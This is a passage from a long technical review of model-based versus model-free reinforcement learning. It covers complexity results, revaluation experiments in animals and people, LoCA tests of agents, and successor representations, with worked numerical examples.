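Even F is a weak kind of model. It predicts average features under a single policy, without separate predictions for each action. In the example, F wrongly predicts a one-in-three chance that the episode ends in every state. The theorem also assumes fixed features, while a deep network changes its features throughout training. One can apply the theorem to the last layer of a trained network, but only by treating the activations that feed into that layer as fixed.

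Parr and colleagues' analysis does suggest why training might favour features that capture the dynamics. They show that the error left in the Bellman equation is the sum of two parts, one from predicting the reward badly and one from predicting the next features badly. If the features predict both perfectly, the values are exact. But the values can also be exact when both predictions are wrong, because the two parts can cancel. Suppose the single feature in the example is the true value itself, 8.1, 9 and 10 in the three states. Then w = 1 gives exact values, although the feature predicts neither the reward nor its own next value correctly. A network that learned this feature would have exact values without a good model.

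### Whether dynamics are simpler than values

Training does not require a model, but a network might still learn one because it is more compact than the values themselves, as with the rule for the falling ball. The difference could be large in environments where a short rule generates the dynamics but the best values follow a complicated pattern.

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) give a clear example in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips two different bits, and the agent receives a reward when all bits are 0. The transition rule is simple, but the agent can reach the reward only if the number of 1s is even, because flipping two bits never changes whether that number is odd or even. The agent can reach 0000 from 0110 in one move but can never reach it from 0111. Anything that computes the optimal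 values must therefore compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

Zhu and colleagues measure complexity using circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed depth, meaning a fixed limit on the number of gates on any path from input to output. Such circuits can compute the transition rule with a number of gates polynomial in n, but need exponentially many to compute parity. Zhu and colleagues extend the result to a broader family, in which a counter moves through the positions of a string and the agent decides whether to flip the current bit.

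Kefan Dong and colleagues had found a similar contrast in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In their environment, the state is a single number, and each action changes it according to a piecewise linear function with at most three pieces. Yet the optimal Q-function is a fractal, and the optimal policy has exponentially many pieces. Any polynomial-size network that approximates either one yields less reward than the optimal policy.

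Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider the gap found by Zhu and colleagues too small to be significant. Parity becomes easy once the depth may grow slowly with n, because a tree of gates can combine the bits in pairs. Feng and Zhong therefore build environments around 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The transitions and rewards remain simple, but computing the optimal policy or the optimal values is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. In a second class of environments, the policy is also simple and only the values are hard. Feng and Zhong tentatively rank models as the easiest to represent, followed by policies and then values.

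Zhu and colleagues also trained an agent on ordinary simulated robots in five environments, including a walking ant and a hopping leg, using a model-free algorithm called soft actor-critic. They then fitted small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to the transitions, the rewards and the agent's Q-values. The relative error was much larger for the Q-values in every environment. This is weaker evidence than the theorems. The Q-values were estimates, and some of their irregularity may come from imperfect learning. The comparison also favours the transitions, because a robot's next state closely resembles its present one, so a network that copied its input would already have a low relative error.

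A network trained on values may not encode the dynamics, even if the dynamics are simpler. The network must still output the values, and knowing the rule for a single step isn't enough to produce them. In the bit-flipping environment, the efficient way to find out whether the reward is within reach is to check the parity of the 1s, which doesn't require predicting what any flip will do. In the 3-SAT environments, a network with a fixed number of layers could store the rule but could not search through its consequences. Simple dynamics are most useful to an agent that can use more computation when choosing an action, through additional layers, repeated passes or an external search program. The theorems also concern which functions a network can represent, and training may not find the most compact one.

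The ranking can also be reversed. If a game plays an elaborate film in the background and rewards pressing one button, the values are trivial, but a full model would have to predict the film. Sun and colleagues mention this as a reason to expect model-free methods to do better in some cases, since learning a model can waste effort on unimportant parts of the environment. Nobody knows which situation is typical, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a randomly chosen environment would have simple dynamics and complex values.

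The case for encoding the dynamics is stronger when one agent must pursue many goals. Each new goal adds a value function to represent, while the transitions stay the same. Letcher and colleagues show that the Q-values for a sufficiently varied set of goals also uniquely determine those transitions.

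## Testing behaviour by changing the task

Learners with and without a model can hold the same values, so experimenters use revaluation tests to tell them apart. The experimenter changes the rewards or transitions in one part of a task, then checks whether the agent's choices elsewhere adjust before it has any new experience there. This doesn't require looking inside the agent, so the method works for rats, people and programs.

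### Devalued food

The standard test in psychology is outcome devaluation. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe the procedure in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* A rat learns that each of two levers delivers pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then takes the rat away from the levers and makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. Finally, the rat returns to the levers, which no longer deliver food.

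The levers deliver no food during the test because otherwise the rat could learn then that one of them now produces something unpleasant, and a model-free learner would adjust too. Without food, the rat can avoid that lever only by combining its knowledge of which flavour the lever produces with its knowledge that this flavour is now bad. A cached value for the lever would not change, because the rat has not pressed it since the illness. The second lever is a control for a general loss of appetite, which would reduce pressing on both.

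Rats usually pass this test early in training. After long training under suitable conditions, they fail it and keep pressing for food they no longer want. Damage to the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning from reward, can produce either result. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* reports that rats with lesions in the dorsomedial striatum stop adjusting to changes in the reward's value, while rats with lesions in the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum still adjust even after overtraining.

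Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan offered an explanation in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). They proposed that the brain estimates values both from a model and from a cache, and acts on whichever estimate is less uncertain. A model makes good use of scarce experience, but searching through it introduces errors that practice doesn't remove. Cached values start out inaccurate and improve with practice. If, for example, the search always leaves an error of about 1 point and the cached value has an error of 8/√n points after n trials, the two errors are equal after 64 trials, and from then on the rat should rely on the cache.

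If this account is right, an overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for devalued food may still know what the lever does. Its pressing shows that this knowledge did not control the choice, but not that the rat has no model.

### The two-step task

Outcome devaluation gives one before-and-after comparison per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) uses a task that repeats a similar test over many trials. Participants first pick one of two symbols, A or B. Symbol A leads to state a with probability 0.7 and to state b with probability 0.3, and for B the probabilities are reversed. Each state offers two further symbols, and the one the participant picks may pay money. The chance of payment for each of these four symbols drifts between 0.25 and 0.75, so there is always something new to learn.

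The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant picks A, lands in state b and wins. To keep the arithmetic short, let each second-stage state have a single symbol, let all values start at 0.5 and let the learning rate be 0.4. The simplest model-free learner credits the win to the action it took:

Q(A) = 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7

Q(B) is still 0.5, so the learner repeats A. A model-based learner credits the win to state b, whose value rises to 0.7, and computes the first-stage values from the transition probabilities:

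Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

It switches to B, because B is the better route to state b. The same calculation for all four kinds of trial gives:

| After choosing A | Model-free: Q(A), Q(B) | Model-based: Q(A), Q(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.70, 0.50: repeat | 0.64, 0.56: repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.70, 0.50: repeat | 0.56, 0.64: switch |
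| Common transition, no reward | 0.30, 0.50: switch | 0.36, 0.44: switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.30, 0.50: switch | 0.44, 0.36: repeat |

Only the reward affects the model-free learner, while a rare transition reverses the reward's effect on the model-based learner. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction between reward and transition.

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each. They told the participants beforehand that the transition probabilities were fixed and that each first-stage symbol led mainly to one state, but not which one. As a group, the participants showed both patterns. They were more likely to repeat a choice after a reward, and the size of this effect depended on the transition. Individually, the effect of reward was clearly positive in 14 of the 17 participants, and the interaction between reward and transition was clearly positive in 10.

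Daw and colleagues then fitted a hybrid learner, which computes both kinds of value and mixes them:

Q = w Q(model-based) + (1 − w) Q(model-free)

The median w was 0.39. On the worked trial above, a participant with this weight would value A at about 0.65 and B at about 0.55, so they would still tend to repeat A, though less strongly than a purely model-free learner.

Rats show a similar mixture of model-free and model-based learning. Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, built the task as a maze in which the rats' choices affected how long they waited for food. Over 357 sessions with seven rats, a hybrid learner explained the choices better than either strategy alone.

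The weight w describes choices but doesn't show that anybody plans at the moment of choosing. Daw and colleagues themselves suggest that a model's predictions might train a model-free habit, which could later reproduce the planner's choices without further planning. Dyna works in much the same way.

### Model-free agents that look model-based

The original task barely rewards planning. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and a model-free agent on 55.8%. This gives an animal little reason to adopt a demanding strategy, so researchers adapting the task for animals made it less random. Akam and colleagues studied a version with a single option in each second-stage state and common transitions that occur with probability 0.8. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap from time to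 time. In this version, the model-based agent won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

But in this version the simple model-free agent also showed the interaction between reward and transition, even though its updates ignored transitions. This happened because of the values it had learned before the trial. When those values strongly favour one action, that action is usually the correct one. A correct action leads to either a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8. For an incorrect action, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2. These two kinds of trial therefore tend to come from periods when the agent already had a strong preference and would have repeated its choice anyway. Adding a term to the regression for whether the previous choice was correct removed the false interaction but kept the model-based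 agent's real one.

That correction doesn't detect an agent that treats the last reward as a cue. Akam and colleagues gave a model-free learner four states for its first-stage choice, defined by where the previous trial ended and whether it was rewarded. The agent learned to choose A after a reward in a or no reward in b, and B otherwise. These four rules reproduce the model-based column of the table, although the agent doesn't use transition probabilities. A longer record of choices can distinguish it from a model-based learner, because only the last trial affects its choices, whereas earlier trials have a gradually fading influence on a model-based learner.

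A cleverer agent keeps track of which state is currently more likely to give a reward. If it starts out considering both states equally likely to be the better one and is then rewarded in state b, its probability that b is better rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. It then follows a fixed rule of choosing B when b is probably better. This "latent-state" agent earned about as much reward as the model-based one, and its choices looked much the same even over many trials. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting both complete algorithms to the choices and comparing the fits.

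The latent-state agent does seem to know something about its environment, since it tracks a hidden fact and expects that fact to change occasionally. But it doesn't predict where A and B lead. If an experimenter made A the usual route to b, the agent would keep choosing B whenever it believed that b was better.

### Model-based agents that look model-free

The test can also err in the opposite direction. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine argued that people may plan with whole sequences of actions, such as "A, then the left symbol", and carry them out regardless of the state in between. Someone who wins with such a sequence learns only that it led to money and repeats it whatever the transition was. The person has used a model to choose between sequences, but the data show the effect of reward expected from a model-free learner.

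In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) point out that this explanation depends on the task having only two outcomes, money or no money. They replaced these with payoffs from −5 to 5, which encourages people to keep track of the path that led to each payoff. When people represent the task this way, planning with sequences no longer produces choices that look model-free. In two experiments, participants still showed the model-free effect, and there was separate evidence that they used sequences.

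People may also plan with the wrong model. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated purely model-based agents that misunderstood the task. One had a learning rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones. In the simplified example, a reward after a common transition puts A ahead of B by 0.16, while a reward after a rare transition puts A behind by only 0.04. On average across the two kinds of transition, a reward makes A more attractive. The standard analysis counts that average as model-free influence, even though the agent has no cached value for A.

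Feher da Silva and Hare then gave people the same task with a story about magic carpets or spaceships that explained the rare transitions. The median model-based weight, w, was 0.76 in one group and 0.79 in the other, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment. The published paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), concludes that when people get better instructions, their choices show little or no simple model-free influence. The groups had only 21 and 24 members, and Morris and Cushman's results count against the stronger claim that people don't learn in a model-free way. But the story experiments show that w partly measures how well people understood the instructions.

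Reaction times and mouse movements can supplement the data on choices. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) added reaction times in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) recorded mouse movements and found what their title calls *structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*. In the terms used earlier for networks, a person can encode a model without using it to make choices.

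A single, unannounced change avoids many of these difficulties. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment by Jan Gläscher and colleagues, who taught people the transitions thoroughly before telling them what the final states were worth. As with Tolman's rats, the participants' first good choices could not have come from cached rewards. The model-based advantage faded quickly once they started collecting rewards, so an average over the whole session would have understated what they knew at the start.

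### A recurrent network that passes

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues gave a version of the two-step task to a recurrent neural network, which has a memory because it carries some of its activations from one step to the next. Its inputs were the current screen, its last action and the last reward. They trained it over many episodes of the task with an actor-critic algorithm, an ordinary model-free method, and then froze its weights. The frozen network still learned within each episode, and it tended to switch its choice after a reward that followed a rare transition, which is the model-based pattern.

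Because the weights were frozen, anything the network learned during an episode had to be stored in its activations. The training algorithm had changed the weights slowly and without a model, but the trained network adapted within a few trials, using a procedure that nobody had programmed. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. In Akam and colleagues' simplified task, responding correctly to rare transitions raises the share of rewarded trials from about 59% to 65%, so any algorithm that adjusts a network towards more reward will reinforce that response if the network can produce it.

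This clearly shows that a model-free training procedure can produce an agent whose behaviour passes a standard test for model-based choice. It is less clear what the network has learned. It might predict where each action leads and compare the values of those states, or it might use the latent-state strategy, which gives nearly the same choices. The latent-state strategy suits a recurrent network well because the memory has to hold only one number, the probability that b is currently the better state. If the transition probabilities stay the same throughout training, the weights can contain the rule "if b is better, choose B".

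One way to test this is to swap the common and rare transitions while the weights stay frozen. A network with the fixed rule would keep taking the wrong route, while one that estimates transitions from recent trials would correct itself after a few of them. The test is much weaker if swapped transitions were common in training, because the network could then have learned one rule for each arrangement. A behavioural test can show that an agent generalises from a model only if training did not prepare the agent for the change.

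A split between flexible and habitual behaviour also does not imply that the flexible part contains a model. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) trained an agent made of two recurrent networks. One proposed simple default actions and the other could override them. In a navigation task with two possible goals, the complete agent went to the goal indicated by a cue. When the researchers removed the overriding network, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the goal that had been more frequent in training. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex similarly revert to familiar destinations. But the experiment does not require either network to predict the next state.

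### Local changes in larger environments

For agents that keep learning after the change, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) propose a test called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA, in *The LoCA Regret*. The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains until its learning has settled. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2.
2. The payment at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode close to T1, behind a one-way passage, so it experiences the new payment but can't visit the rest of the environment.
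3. The agent starts elsewhere and continues training. At intervals, the researchers check whether it goes to T2 from the middle.

With a discount factor of 0.97, a reward loses half its value in about 23 steps. The agent should therefore prefer T1 in the first phase and T2 after the change, unless the one it should prefer is at least 23 steps further away than the other. Van Seijen and colleagues' grid is 25 squares long, so a change at one end reverses the best direction almost everywhere.

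The score is the regret, which adds up the failures over the third phase:

regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of test episodes in which the agent reaches T2 at the i-th check, and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. If checks come every 1,000 steps and the fractions are 0, 0.5 and then 1 at every later check, the regret is 1,500. An ideal model-based agent scores zero, because it already goes to T2 at the first check.

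| Method in the grid | LoCA regret, in thousands of steps |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 39.5 |
| Sarsa(0.95), a model-free relative of Q-learning | 14.9 |
| One-step model, full value iteration | 0 |
| The same, with irrelevant features that enlarge the state space fivefold | 0 |
| One-step model, one value update per step | 1.7 |
| Two-step model that assumes the agent's usual policy | 24.9 |
| Five-step model that assumes the agent's usual policy | 34.8 |

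The irrelevant features made the model-based agent learn more slowly in ordinary training, but they did not affect its LoCA score. How fast an agent learns one task is therefore a poor measure of whether it uses a model.

The last two rows show that a model can make accurate predictions for the agent's old policy and still be nearly useless for finding a new one. The five-step model predicts where the agent will be if it takes one action and then follows its old policy for four steps. In the first phase, that policy heads for T1. One step towards T2 followed by four steps of the old policy still ends three steps nearer to T1, so the model never predicts a journey to T2.

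van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model and searches with it before each move. The task was a variant of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart must rock back and forth to climb a hill. MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2.2 thousand steps, against 7.3 thousand for Sarsa. That is a large improvement, but it falls short of the zero that a good model and thorough planning would give. The likely reason, which van Seijen and colleagues did not confirm, is that parts of MuZero also depend on its usual policy. A second program with a learned model, PlaNet, never solved the task and so received no score.

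*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) tested PlaNet again, along with DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. The task used a simulated two-jointed arm that the agents observed only as images. Both agents adapted poorly to the local change.

One cause is the replay buffer. Suppose it contains 900 old records in which T1 gives a reward of 4 and 100 new ones in which T1 gives a reward of 1. A model fitted to all of them predicts a reward of 3.7, so the agent still heads for T1. The prediction falls below T2's reward of 2 only when the old records make up less than a third of the total. But deleting all the old records creates another problem, because a network that trains only on the area around T1 gradually forgets the rest of the environment.

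*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) therefore proposes deleting old records only near new ones. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes dividing the environment among several models, so that updating one leaves the others intact. Both methods enabled agents such as PlaNet and Dreamer to adapt. The repairs concerned how the agents kept their models up to date, so the earlier failures came from planning with an outdated model and don't show that the agents had no model or could not plan.

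All these LoCA tasks change the rewards but keep the transitions the same. An agent that adapts to new rewards may still fail when the transitions change, such as when a familiar route leads somewhere new.

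## Successor representations and the tests that expose them

Some learners adapt at once when rewards change but not when transitions change. The best-known example stores, for each state, how often the agent can expect to visit every other state afterward. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced this table in 1993 as the successor representation. An agent that uses it can pass outcome devaluation and most other reward tests without planning, so passing them doesn't show that an agent has a one-step model of its environment.

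### Counting future visits

The successor representation is a matrix M whose entry M(s,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows its policy. A visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ, so the starting state counts as 1. In the six-state example with γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in state 1 moves to state 3 on the first step and to state 5 on the second. Row 1 of M therefore contains 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for states 1, 3 and 5, and zero for the others.

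Let P be the table of transition probabilities under the agent's policy. P² then gives the probabilities two steps ahead, P³ gives them three steps ahead, and so on. Adding these up with the discount gives

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

where the identity matrix I accounts for the starting state. If R lists the reward in each state, the values are

V = MR

For state 1 this is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, as before. *Reward Bases* derives the formula by writing the values as R + γPR + γ²P²R + … and factoring out R.

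An agent can learn M without knowing P. After each step from s to s′, it changes row s as follows:

M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α [ 1ₛ + γM(s′,·) − M(s,·) ]

Here 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for state s and zeros elsewhere. This is temporal-difference learning with visits in place of rewards. With a learning rate of 1 and all entries starting at zero, row 1 is complete after three passes along the first chain:

| After pass | M(1,1) | M(1,3) | M(1,5) |
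|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The update doesn't use reward, so it also works in a maze without food. This offers another explanation of latent learning. A rat could learn M while exploring, and would then need to change only one entry of R when it found food.

Choosing an action with M takes little computation, because the agent only multiplies and adds stored numbers, but M takes much more memory than state values do. With 1,000 states, M has a million entries, compared with 1,000 state values. A version with separate entries for each action has S²A entries, as many as a full transition table, so it fails the memory definition of a model-free algorithm that Strehl and colleagues proposed. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Evan Russek and colleagues also hesitate to call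 this learning rule model-free, because M is a kind of long-run transition model.

### Two swaps in the six-state example

Suppose a model-free learner, a successor learner and a model-based learner have finished training on the six states. Each assigns a higher value to state 1 (8.1) than to state 2 (0.81). The experimenter then swaps the rewards, so that state 5 gives a reward of 1 and state 6 gives a reward of 10. The learners experience the change only in episodes that start in state 3 or 4.

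The model-free learner corrects the values of states 3 to 6. It has no new experience of states 1 and 2, so it keeps their values at 8.1 and 0.81 and still starts in state 1. The successor learner updates R. Its row for state 1 still contains 0.81 for state 5, so the new value of state 1 is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The new value of state 2 is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The model-based learner reaches the same values by following its list of successors.

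In a second test, the experimenter starts again with the three trained agents and keeps the rewards the same, but swaps the transitions so that state 3 leads to 6 and state 4 leads to 5. The agents again practise only from states 3 and 4. The successor learner corrects rows 3 and 4 of M, but row 1 changes only when the agent leaves state 1. That row still predicts a visit to state 5, so the agent values state 1 at 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, although the correct value is now 0.81.

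| Learner | V(1), V(2) after the reward swap | V(1), V(2) after the transition swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 8.1, 0.81: starts in 1 | 8.1, 0.81: starts in 1 |
| Successor | 0.81, 8.1: starts in 2 | 8.1, 0.81: starts in 1 |
| Model-based | 0.81, 8.1: starts in 2 | 0.81, 8.1: starts in 2 |

The table assumes that the agent compares stored or computed values of the two starting states. If it could look one step ahead from state 1, it would use state 3's corrected value of 0.9 and compute 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 after either swap, even if everything else it knew was cached. A good test therefore puts the change several steps away from the choice. Russek and colleagues gave a temporal-difference learner this one-step look-ahead in a simulated maze. The learner still failed when they introduced a reward and let it experience only the reward's location, because it had learned nothing about the paths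 leading there.

Their successor learner passed that test but failed a detour test. They blocked its usual route with a barrier and repeatedly placed the learner beside it. The learner learned that this square no longer led onward, but its predictions for squares further back still included visits to the far side, so it walked towards the barrier from the starting point. No setting of the learning rate or other parameters let it pass.

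### Recovering the transitions

A fully learned M determines the transitions under the agent's policy. Rearranging M = (I − γP)⁻¹ gives

P = (I − M⁻¹) / γ

In the six-state example, this returns the four original transitions exactly. If a state offers several actions, P contains only their average under the policy. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show how to separate the actions. If the agent also has a matrix Mₐ of expected visits for taking action a first and following its policy afterwards, the transitions for that action are

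Pₐ = (Mₐ − I) M⁻¹ / γ

So one can recover the full transition function P from a successor learner that keeps separate predictions for each action. In this sense the agent has a model, both before and after the reward swap. But it never carries out the inversion that recovers P, and after the transition swap it behaves differently from an agent that plans with the recovered P.

Inverting M after the transition swap makes the difference visible. Row 3 of the recovered P correctly shows that state 3 leads to state 6. Row 1 has entries of 1, 0.9 and −0.9 for states 3, 5 and 6, which cannot be transition probabilities because one is negative. This happens because row 1 of M still reflects the old route beyond state 3, while row 3 reflects the new one. The recovered P can be consistent with both rows only if it adds a direct transition from state 1 to state 5 and subtracts one from state 1 to state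 6.

Negative probabilities can result from incomplete learning as well as from an M that is outdated because the environment has changed. After only two passes of the original training, row 1 of M still lacks its entry for state 5, and the inversion gives a probability of −0.9 for the transition from state 1 to state 5. In either case, negative probabilities are evidence that the agent's long-run predictions are inconsistent with each other.

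The successor learner does use its long-run predictions. Editing rows 1 and 2 so that row 1 predicts a visit to state 6 and row 2 a visit to state 5 lowers V(1) to 0.81, raises V(2) to 8.1 and makes the agent switch to state 2. Editing rows 3 and 4 in the same way doesn't change its choice between states 1 and 2. The agent therefore uses a model of where its policy leads, but not a model of single transitions.

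For environments too large for a table, André Barreto and colleagues generalised the idea to successor features. These predict the discounted sum of some features φ of future states, rather than visits to individual states:

ψ(s,a) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s)·w, then Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w. For example, a delivery agent might predict that a route will cover a discounted total of 40 kilometres and use 3 litres of fuel. If each kilometre earns 1 point and each litre loses 2, the route is worth 34 points. If the fuel penalty rises to 5 points per litre, the agent can change w and compute the new value, 25, without driving the route again.

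How much of a model successor features provide depends on which features the agent uses. Lehnert and Littman observe that earlier methods learned features for predicting values under the best policy, which brings them close to model-free learning. They therefore require the current state's features to linearly predict the immediate reward and the successor features for every action. They prove that features sorting states into classes can meet this requirement exactly only if all states in a class have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each class. Such features support a one-step model that predicts the reward after any sequence of actions, but the model may leave out much of the environment. In a 3 × 3 grid where only the right-hand column is rewarded, it needs to record the agent's column but not its row.

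### Dependence on the old policy

M can be outdated even when every transition is the same as before. Suppose state 3 in the six-state example had a second action, leading to a state 7 that used to pay nothing. A well-trained agent always went on to state 5 instead, so M(1,7) is zero. If state 7 now pays 20 and the agent finds this out by being placed there, the successor learner computes

V(1) = 0.81 × 10 + 0 × 20 = 8.1

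A model-based learner that considers both actions gets 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. Researchers call this test policy revaluation, because the new reward changes which action is best at an intermediate state. The multi-step models in van Seijen and colleagues' grid had the same weakness, since they predicted where the agent's old policy would take it.

Russek and colleagues examined two ways of repairing the successor representation. In the first, the agent learns one-step transitions and its own past policy, combines them into P and recomputes M at each decision. This agent found the detour around the barrier but failed policy revaluation, because the recomputed M was still based on its past policy.

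In the second repair, the agent stores its past transitions and replays them between decisions to update M. In each update, it assumes it will take the action that now looks best, rather than the one it actually took. With 10,000 replayed samples after the new reward appeared, this agent passed policy revaluation too, and with enough replay it also passed the reward and detour tests. Dyna, which replays experience to update Q-values directly, matched it when both had plenty of replay. With too little replay, Dyna failed all three tests, while the successor learner still adapted to changed rewards.

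An agent that passes all three tests may thus have done the necessary computation during a rest period and only looked up the result when it chose. To detect this, Russek and colleagues propose shortening the rest or filling it with a distracting task. This should impair an agent that depends on replay, whereas one that searches when it chooses should suffer more from time pressure during the choice.

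*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* tested the replay idea with 24 people, who played thieves choosing which buildings to rob. The amounts of money changed later in the task, and participants had to adjust their first choice. The paper favours a role for replay, but only the rewards changed, and a successor learner can handle that without replay. Success in the task therefore does not by itself show that people updated anything like M during rest.

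### Revaluation in people

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) gave people a task with the same structure as the six-state example. In their first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 games. In every game they saw two sequences of three stages leading to different rewards, then said how strongly they preferred one starting stage to the other. Next they saw sequences that began at the second stage, with the rewards swapped, the transitions swapped or, in a control condition, nothing changed. Finally they stated their preference between the two starting stages again, without having seen those stages since the first ratings.

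Participants shifted their preferences more after a reward swap than after a transition swap (t = 2.89 with 57 degrees of freedom, p < 0.01). They also shifted much more after a transition swap than in the control condition (t = 9.05), so they had not simply failed to notice the new transitions. None of the three learners in the table above produces this pattern on its own.

A mixture of model-free and model-based values also fails to explain why participants preferred state 2 more strongly after the reward swap than after the transition swap. With a weight of 0.6 on the model-based values, it gives about 3.73 for state 1 and 5.18 for state 2 after either swap. If successor values replace the model-free ones, the mixture gives 0.81 and 8.1 after the reward swap but 3.73 and 5.18 after the transition swap, so the predicted preference for state 2 is also stronger after the reward swap. Momennejad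 and colleagues therefore suggest that people combine a successor representation with model-based computation. Participants also took longer to respond after transition swaps, possibly because they recomputed values mainly when their stored predictions were no longer valid.

Another possible explanation, without a successor representation, is that people plan with a one-step model but update its transitions more slowly than its rewards. Suppose a model-based learner has a learning rate of 0.1 for transitions. After three experiences each of the new transitions from states 3 and 4, it still gives the old ones a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729. It therefore computes values of 6.12 for state 1 and 2.79 for state 2, and keeps its old choice. Somebody who saw only that choice would mistake the learner for a successor learner.

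Momennejad and colleagues included policy revaluation in a second experiment to address this. Participants moved through rooms in a castle and chose their own actions, rather than watching sequences. Only rewards change in policy revaluation, so updating the transitions slowly does not hurt performance, but a successor learner with an outdated policy should fail.

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, with 520 people who drink alcohol, half of them at high-risk levels. Participants moved through ten states in either a virtual bar or a virtual apartment. In the first trials, they had to take each of the four possible paths once. After participants had learned the best path, the experimenters changed either the rewards or the transitions in the later stages, then returned participants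 to the start.

The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment task adapted well to changed rewards, but after a transition change they were no more likely to change their path than in a control condition where no change was needed. Momennejad and colleagues found a weaker version of this difference. But the same people did about as well in policy revaluation as in the ordinary reward test, which an M based on their practised policy cannot explain.

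Musial and colleagues suggest that people used a successor representation for a random policy. In the example with state 7, this would mean assuming an equal chance of either action in state 3. M(1,5) and M(1,7) would both be 0.405, and a new reward of 20 in state 7 would raise the value of state 1 to

0.405 × 10 + 0.405 × 20 = 12.15

The learner accounts for the new reward but underestimates the value of deliberately going to it. It would still fail to account for a change in transitions. The forced trials at the start might have encouraged such a map, but ordinary temporal-difference updates could not build it from one trip along each path. Musial and colleagues speculate that participants first used a one-step model and then converted it into a table that needs less computation, or that they linked all the states on a path after one trip.

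Musial and colleagues had not planned the successor explanation in advance, and a model-based learner with slow transition updates also reproduces the main pattern. The successor account fits slightly better. Across all participants, the best successor model, which also included some model-free learning, scored about 126 on a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 131 for the equivalent model-based learner. Musial and colleagues accept that the data do not clearly separate the two.

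Response times support the same conclusion, but they need careful interpretation. Participants in the apartment group responded faster after transition changes (529 milliseconds on average) than after reward changes (576 milliseconds), whereas participants in the 2017 experiment were slower after transition changes. The earlier participants also partly adapted to new transitions, while the later ones did not, so the two results are compatible if people recompute values in some tasks and rely on an outdated table in others. A more direct test would give people more practice with the new transitions. The slow model-based learner described above would change its choice after seven experiences of each, when the old transition's probability falls to 0.9⁷ = 0.48, whereas a successor learner would keep its old choice however often it practised from states 3 and 4.

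Both groups of drinkers showed a smaller difference between reward and transition tests in the virtual bar than in the other version of the task, and the fitted models attributed more of their choices in the bar to model-free learning. High-risk drinkers did not rely more on successor-like predictions than low-risk drinkers, although Musial and colleagues had expected them to. A person can evidently rely on different kinds of knowledge in two versions of the same task, so one test doesn't establish how that person chooses in general.

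*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) proposes that memory of individual events could explain the 2017 results. Its program stores each stimulus with its outcome and a context, which is a running blend of recent stimuli. When a stimulus appears again, the program retrieves memories with a similar stimulus and context and averages their outcomes. In simulations, it reproduced the human pattern without a separate successor matrix. This weakens the case for inferring a table like M from revaluation scores. However, the two accounts overlap, because a context that blends successive stimuli also carries information about which states tend to follow each other.

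### Exploration and place cells

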